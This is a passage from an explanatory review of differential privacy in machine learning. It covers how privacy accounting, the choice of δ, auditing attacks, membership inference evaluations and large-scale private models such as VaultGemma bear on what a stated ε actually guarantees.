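### When a tighter method does cost privacy

Google's objection is right about any given model, but one practical warning in the original paper still holds. Suppose a hospital requires ε = 10. If its developer switches from naïve composition to RDP at the same ε, the new model will contain less noise and leak more. In the logistic regression experiment, this switch cut the accuracy loss from .90 to .09 and raised the number of exposed members from 0 to 329.

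The hospital still gets the guarantee it asked for. At a false positive rate of 5%, a guarantee of ε = 3 permits an attacker to flag about 95% of the members, and ε = 10 permits more than 99.99%. Naïve composition had been adding more noise than the guarantee required, which gave patients protection beyond what they were promised. A hospital that chose its ε because earlier models had resisted attacks would need to test again after switching to tighter accounting, or choose a smaller ε.

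If a developer keeps the noise fixed, tighter accounting lowers the published ε but doesn't change how much the model leaks. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that a better analysis can give a casual reader the false impression that privacy loss has fallen.

The choice of δ can have a similar effect. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) points out that the published ε depends on δ even when the underlying guarantee is the same, so an organisation can pick a δ that makes ε look smaller. For example, under zCDP, 10,000 steps with a budget of 0.01 each have a total ε of about 5.3 if δ is 10⁻⁵, but about 7.3 if δ is 10⁻¹⁰. The published 2020 US census guarantee of ε = 19.61 uses the smaller δ. Publishing the full curve of ε against δ would avoid the problem, but a curve is harder to interpret and compare than a single number.

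## Why measured leakage falls below the guarantee, and how privacy claims are judged

Jayaraman and Evans measured far less leakage than the guarantee allows, but their experiments could not show whether their attacks were too weak or the proof behind ε overstates what any attacker could learn. A developer whose model has a stated ε of 10 needs to know which explanation is right, because the model may be much safer than an ε of 10 would imply if the proof is pessimistic, but a better attack could expose its training data if the ones tested were weak.

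### Weak attacks or a pessimistic proof

Researchers have looked for the answer with privacy audits, which turn an attack's success into a lower bound on ε. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) trained many models on a normal data set and many on a poisoned copy, with k records replaced by planted ones. They then counted how often a test classed each kind of model as poisoned. If the rate is p₁ for the poisoned models and p₀ for the clean ones, ε must be at least ln(p₁/p₀)/k, ignoring δ. To allow for chance, they used the low end of the confidence interval for p₁ and the high end for p₀. The number of models therefore limits how high the lower bound can be. With 500 models of each kind and one planted record, even a perfect attack gives a lower bound of only 4.54.

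Clipping makes most planted records less effective because it shrinks the large gradients they rely on. On a dataset of small clothing images, a standard poisoning attack gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11 for models trained with clipping but no noise, even though such models have no finite ε. Jagielski and colleagues instead planted records along the direction in which the training data varies least, where a small change is easier to detect. Their lower bounds were about ten times higher than those from earlier attacks and within about a factor of ten of the proven ε. They describe Jayaraman and Evans's paper as closely related earlier work with a different aim and much weaker attacks.

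In 2021, Milad Nasr and colleagues closed the remaining gap in an extreme case. Their attacker saw every training step and chose the whole data set, so that the model trained on either one record or none. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the same approach still found an ε below 1 where the proven bound was 8. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) then reported nearly tight results on ordinary data. It cites Jayaraman and Evans for the conjecture that the analysis of DP-SGD is too conservative, and its experiments contradict that conjecture for an attacker with every power the proof allows.

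That attacker sees every noisy update and can insert a "canary" gradient, which is zero in every coordinate except one, where it equals the clipping threshold C. At each step the attacker reads the update's value in that coordinate. These readings scatter around C if the canary was inserted and around zero otherwise. The attacker only has to tell apart two bell curves of known shape, so in a test of the method, 1,000 readings gave an estimate that had previously taken 100 million. Each step provides new readings, so two training runs are enough.

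For a CIFAR-10 model with a stated ε of 8, the audit found an ε of at least 7.09 with a Bayesian method and 5.80 with a more conservative confidence interval. When the attacker could only plant one image before training and query the finished model, the audited value fell to about 1.6, even though Nasr and colleagues trained 2,000 models to measure it. Other data sets and networks gave even lower values. The attackers in the 2019 study had similarly limited access, which explains much of the gap between the leakage they measured and the guarantee. The stronger attacker is realistic in federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send updates to a central server that can inspect them.

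Audits of this kind also catch software bugs. Nasr and colleagues tested a program that mistakenly clipped each batch's average gradient instead of each record's gradient. Its claimed ε was 1.27, but the audit showed that the actual value was above 35.

### What an attacker can learn from the finished model

Most developers publish only the final model, so they would benefit if hiding the intermediate training steps improved privacy. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, showed that part of the apparent benefit came from weak attacks. The privacy proof holds for any starting parameters, so they chose the worst ones they could construct. At a stated ε of 10, their audit of the final CIFAR-10 model reached an ε of 6.95 with 1,000 training records and 4.96 with the full data set.

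In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) let the attacker choose a sequence of gradients before training and then see only the final model. When the crafted gradient was inserted at every step, the measured leakage matched the proven ε, so hiding the intermediate models gave no extra protection. When it was inserted at only some steps, the measured leakage usually stayed below the proven ε. They found strong evidence that part of this gap is extra privacy when batches are small relative to the noise, because later steps then help hide the effects of earlier ones.

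Audits that use less compute can miss leakage for a different reason. Many auditors now plant many records in a single training run and guess which ones the model trained on. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) proves that this method can miss leakage even with the best possible guesses. Suppose an algorithm reports only whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. Someone who knows every bit but one can work out the last with certainty, so the algorithm has no finite ε, but an auditor who has to guess all the bits at once does no better than chance. DP-SGD has a similar problem because each step releases a sum in which the planted records obscure one another.

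Theoretical work also suggests that an attacker with a very large amount of similar data could do better than current audits indicate. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) studies an algorithm that publishes the noisy average of n records drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. To match an attacker who knows the whole population, an ordinary attacker may need on the order of n + n²ρ² other records from it, where ρ measures the added error. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, that is about a million records, whereas existing attacks use only about as many as the model was trained on. The result concerns averages rather than neural networks.

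### An audit result near zero

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, say that earlier audits came within about 30% of the proven ε in a broad range of settings. They then changed DP-SGD so that the audits fail but the proven ε stays the same. After each pass through the data, their version scores every record by the largest entry in its gradient and drops the highest-scoring records in each class for the rest of training. On CIFAR-10, it dropped five records per class after each pass, or 10% of the data over 100 passes.

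The proof still holds because a record's score depends only on that record and on the model, which is already private. If two data sets differ by one record, removing the k highest-scoring records from each leaves two sets that still differ by at most one record. Every later step therefore has the same guarantee as before.

These are the audited values for small image networks with a stated ε of 10, where the attacker plants one record and sees only the final model:

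| Planted record | Data set | Ordinary DP-SGD | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the model | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image altered to fool the model | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Image with a wrong label | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image with a wrong label | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Least-variance record of Jagielski and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Least-variance record of Jagielski and colleagues | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |

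Even without the filter, these audits give results well below 10. The filter reduced accuracy only slightly in most tests, although it lowered the accuracy of a network for the Purchase-100 shopping data by 4.6 percentage points at ε = 10.

A value near zero could mean the filter really improves privacy, because unusual records are often the most exposed and the filter stops the model from training on them. Modi and colleagues also checked the remaining records and found none as exposed as a planted record under ordinary DP-SGD.

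The audits could also miss leakage. They plant an odd record and look for its trace, but the filter removes such records, often early in training. The audits therefore provide little evidence about harmful records that the filter would keep. Modi and colleagues tried to design such a record, but in their best attempt the filter still removed it after about 17 of the 100 passes on average. A single unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no such record exists.

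An attacker who can insert gradients directly defeats the filter. Modi and colleagues planted 500 gradients pointing one way and 600 slightly smaller ones pointing the other way, so the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the first group and exposed the second, which raised the audited ε for the planted records as a group from 4.43 to 27.26. They could not reproduce this with real inputs. The filter may therefore protect people against an outsider who sees only the finished model, but it doesn't justify a smaller ε in general.

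### Whether useful models need large budgets

At ε = 1, the CIFAR-100 network in the 2019 study learned nothing. Later results on the easier CIFAR-10 are better, but they still show much lower accuracy with privacy than without it. Modi and colleagues cite work up to 2022 with a best accuracy of 60% at ε near 1 and over 80% at ε near 8, compared with more than 99% without privacy.

More training data can make private models much more accurate. In 2019, the Purchase-100 network reached 60.5% accuracy without privacy protection. The DP-SGD network that Modi and colleagues trained on the same kind of data reached 74.5% at ε = 2 and 87.7% at ε = 10. Their filter dropped 10,000 records, which they report as 6.5% of the training set, so the full set had about 154,000 records, compared with 10,000 in 2019. The noise added at each step does not grow with batch size, so it matters less when batches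 are larger. With more data, a developer can use larger batches without including each record more often.

Google took this approach much further with VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. In the technical report *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe training it from scratch with an ε of at most 2, using batches of about 518,000 text sequences, compared with the 200 records per batch that Jayaraman and Evans used. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Google's non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.0% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible ending to a passage, it scored 39.1%, below GPT-2's 47.9%. The developers judged it about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

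These gains come mainly from larger data sets, more computing power and refinements of DP-SGD. They would probably have happened without the 2019 study, whose documented influence is on auditing.

VaultGemma's small ε also protects less than it might seem to, because it covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens (words and word fragments) rather than a whole document or person. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in the announcement *VaultGemma*, explain that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model responds almost as if it had not been trained on that sequence, but it can learn and repeat a fact that appears in many. They recommend protecting each user's data as a whole where developers can tell which data belongs to whom.

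Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. Under the general rule for groups of records, seven sequences with an ε of 2 each have a combined ε of 14, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million instead of 7.4. This is only an upper limit. The developers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, checked whether it continued them, and found no memorised text. That test detects copied passages, so it can't rule out that the model reveals a fact in other words.

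Benchmark scores may also understate the harm that privacy does to a model's performance. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with six billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some on topics too recent for its original training data. They then had it write articles and checked each factual claim automatically. On recent AI topics, 37.7% of the claims were correct without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The unit of protection was a sequence of 512 tokens. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% were correct, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 brought no measurable gain on these topics. The drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant on the AI articles, but it was on a larger set of science articles. The private models often did better on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a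 model predicts text, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the errors.

### What a claim at large ε is worth

Alberto Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argued in 2022 that the privacy budgets common in machine learning guarantee almost nothing. The arithmetic supports this claim for an attacker who can tolerate some false alarms. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows an attacker to identify every member while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand.

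The guarantee can still limit an attacker who must avoid nearly all false alarms. If the attacker may wrongly flag only one non-member in a million, ε = 8 limits them to correctly identifying about 0.3% of members. Even under that restriction, ε = 200 gives no meaningful limit.

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, a position paper from November 2025, defends ε on different grounds. It argues that the difficulty comes from judging privacy risks in context, which any rigorous alternative would also have to do. This is a good reason not to abandon ε for an untested defence, but it doesn't make a very large ε informative.

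When the guarantee is too weak to reassure anyone, developers have to rely on attacks to judge privacy, so the quality of those attacks is critical. Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr made this point in 2024 in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading*. One of the defences they broke, HAMP, replaces a model's confidence scores with uninformative ones but leaves its answers unchanged, so an attack that relied on the scores could have made it look safe. Their attack ignores the scores and instead shifts and flips an image in 18 ways, recording how often the model still gives the expected label. When Modi and colleagues repeated the test on deliberately mislabelled images, the attack identified 28.5% of the training-set members while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members.

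A competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested attacks on models, including some with large privacy budgets. Four participants trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from genetic data, and contestants tried to work out which records were in each participant's training data. Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, combined seven attack models with the target's prediction error. This combined attack ranked first against the models without privacy and those with ε = 200, but not against those with ε = 10. At ε = 200, it still detected members, while a well-known attack based on a single signal failed.

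This is direct evidence that ε = 200 can allow detectable leakage, though in conditions that favour the attacker. Each plant had 125,767 genetic features, and the contestants had at most 95 possible training records for any participant, so the models were prone to overfitting. The attacker also knew which records belonged to one of the four participants, and the final test had only 73 records.

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer argue that such conditions make membership inference look more dangerous than it is. They count an attack as a real threat only if it works on an accurate model that does not overfit, takes a reasonable amount of computation, and is right about at least 95% of the candidates it flags as members when one candidate in ten is a member. An attack with a false positive rate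 of 0.1% would have to find at least 17% of the members to be right that often. None of the attacks they reviewed met all these conditions. Attacks on Jayaraman and Evans's CIFAR-100 network would also fail, because that network was heavily overfitted.

Their warning about overfitted test models is sound, but some of the conditions are too strict for judging harm. An insurer, for example, could act on a 70% chance that someone's record was in a data set of patients with a certain disease. They also treat an attack as impractical if it requires training several extra models, but that takes little computation for networks as small as those in the 2019 study, though it takes a lot for a large language model.

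Official bodies take the risk of membership inference more seriously. According to Jebreel and colleagues, NIST and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office both regard it as a possible breach of training data confidentiality. NIST has also completed SP 800-226, its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees, and launched a registry of deployments, according to Metavert's *Differential Privacy vs Federated Learning*.
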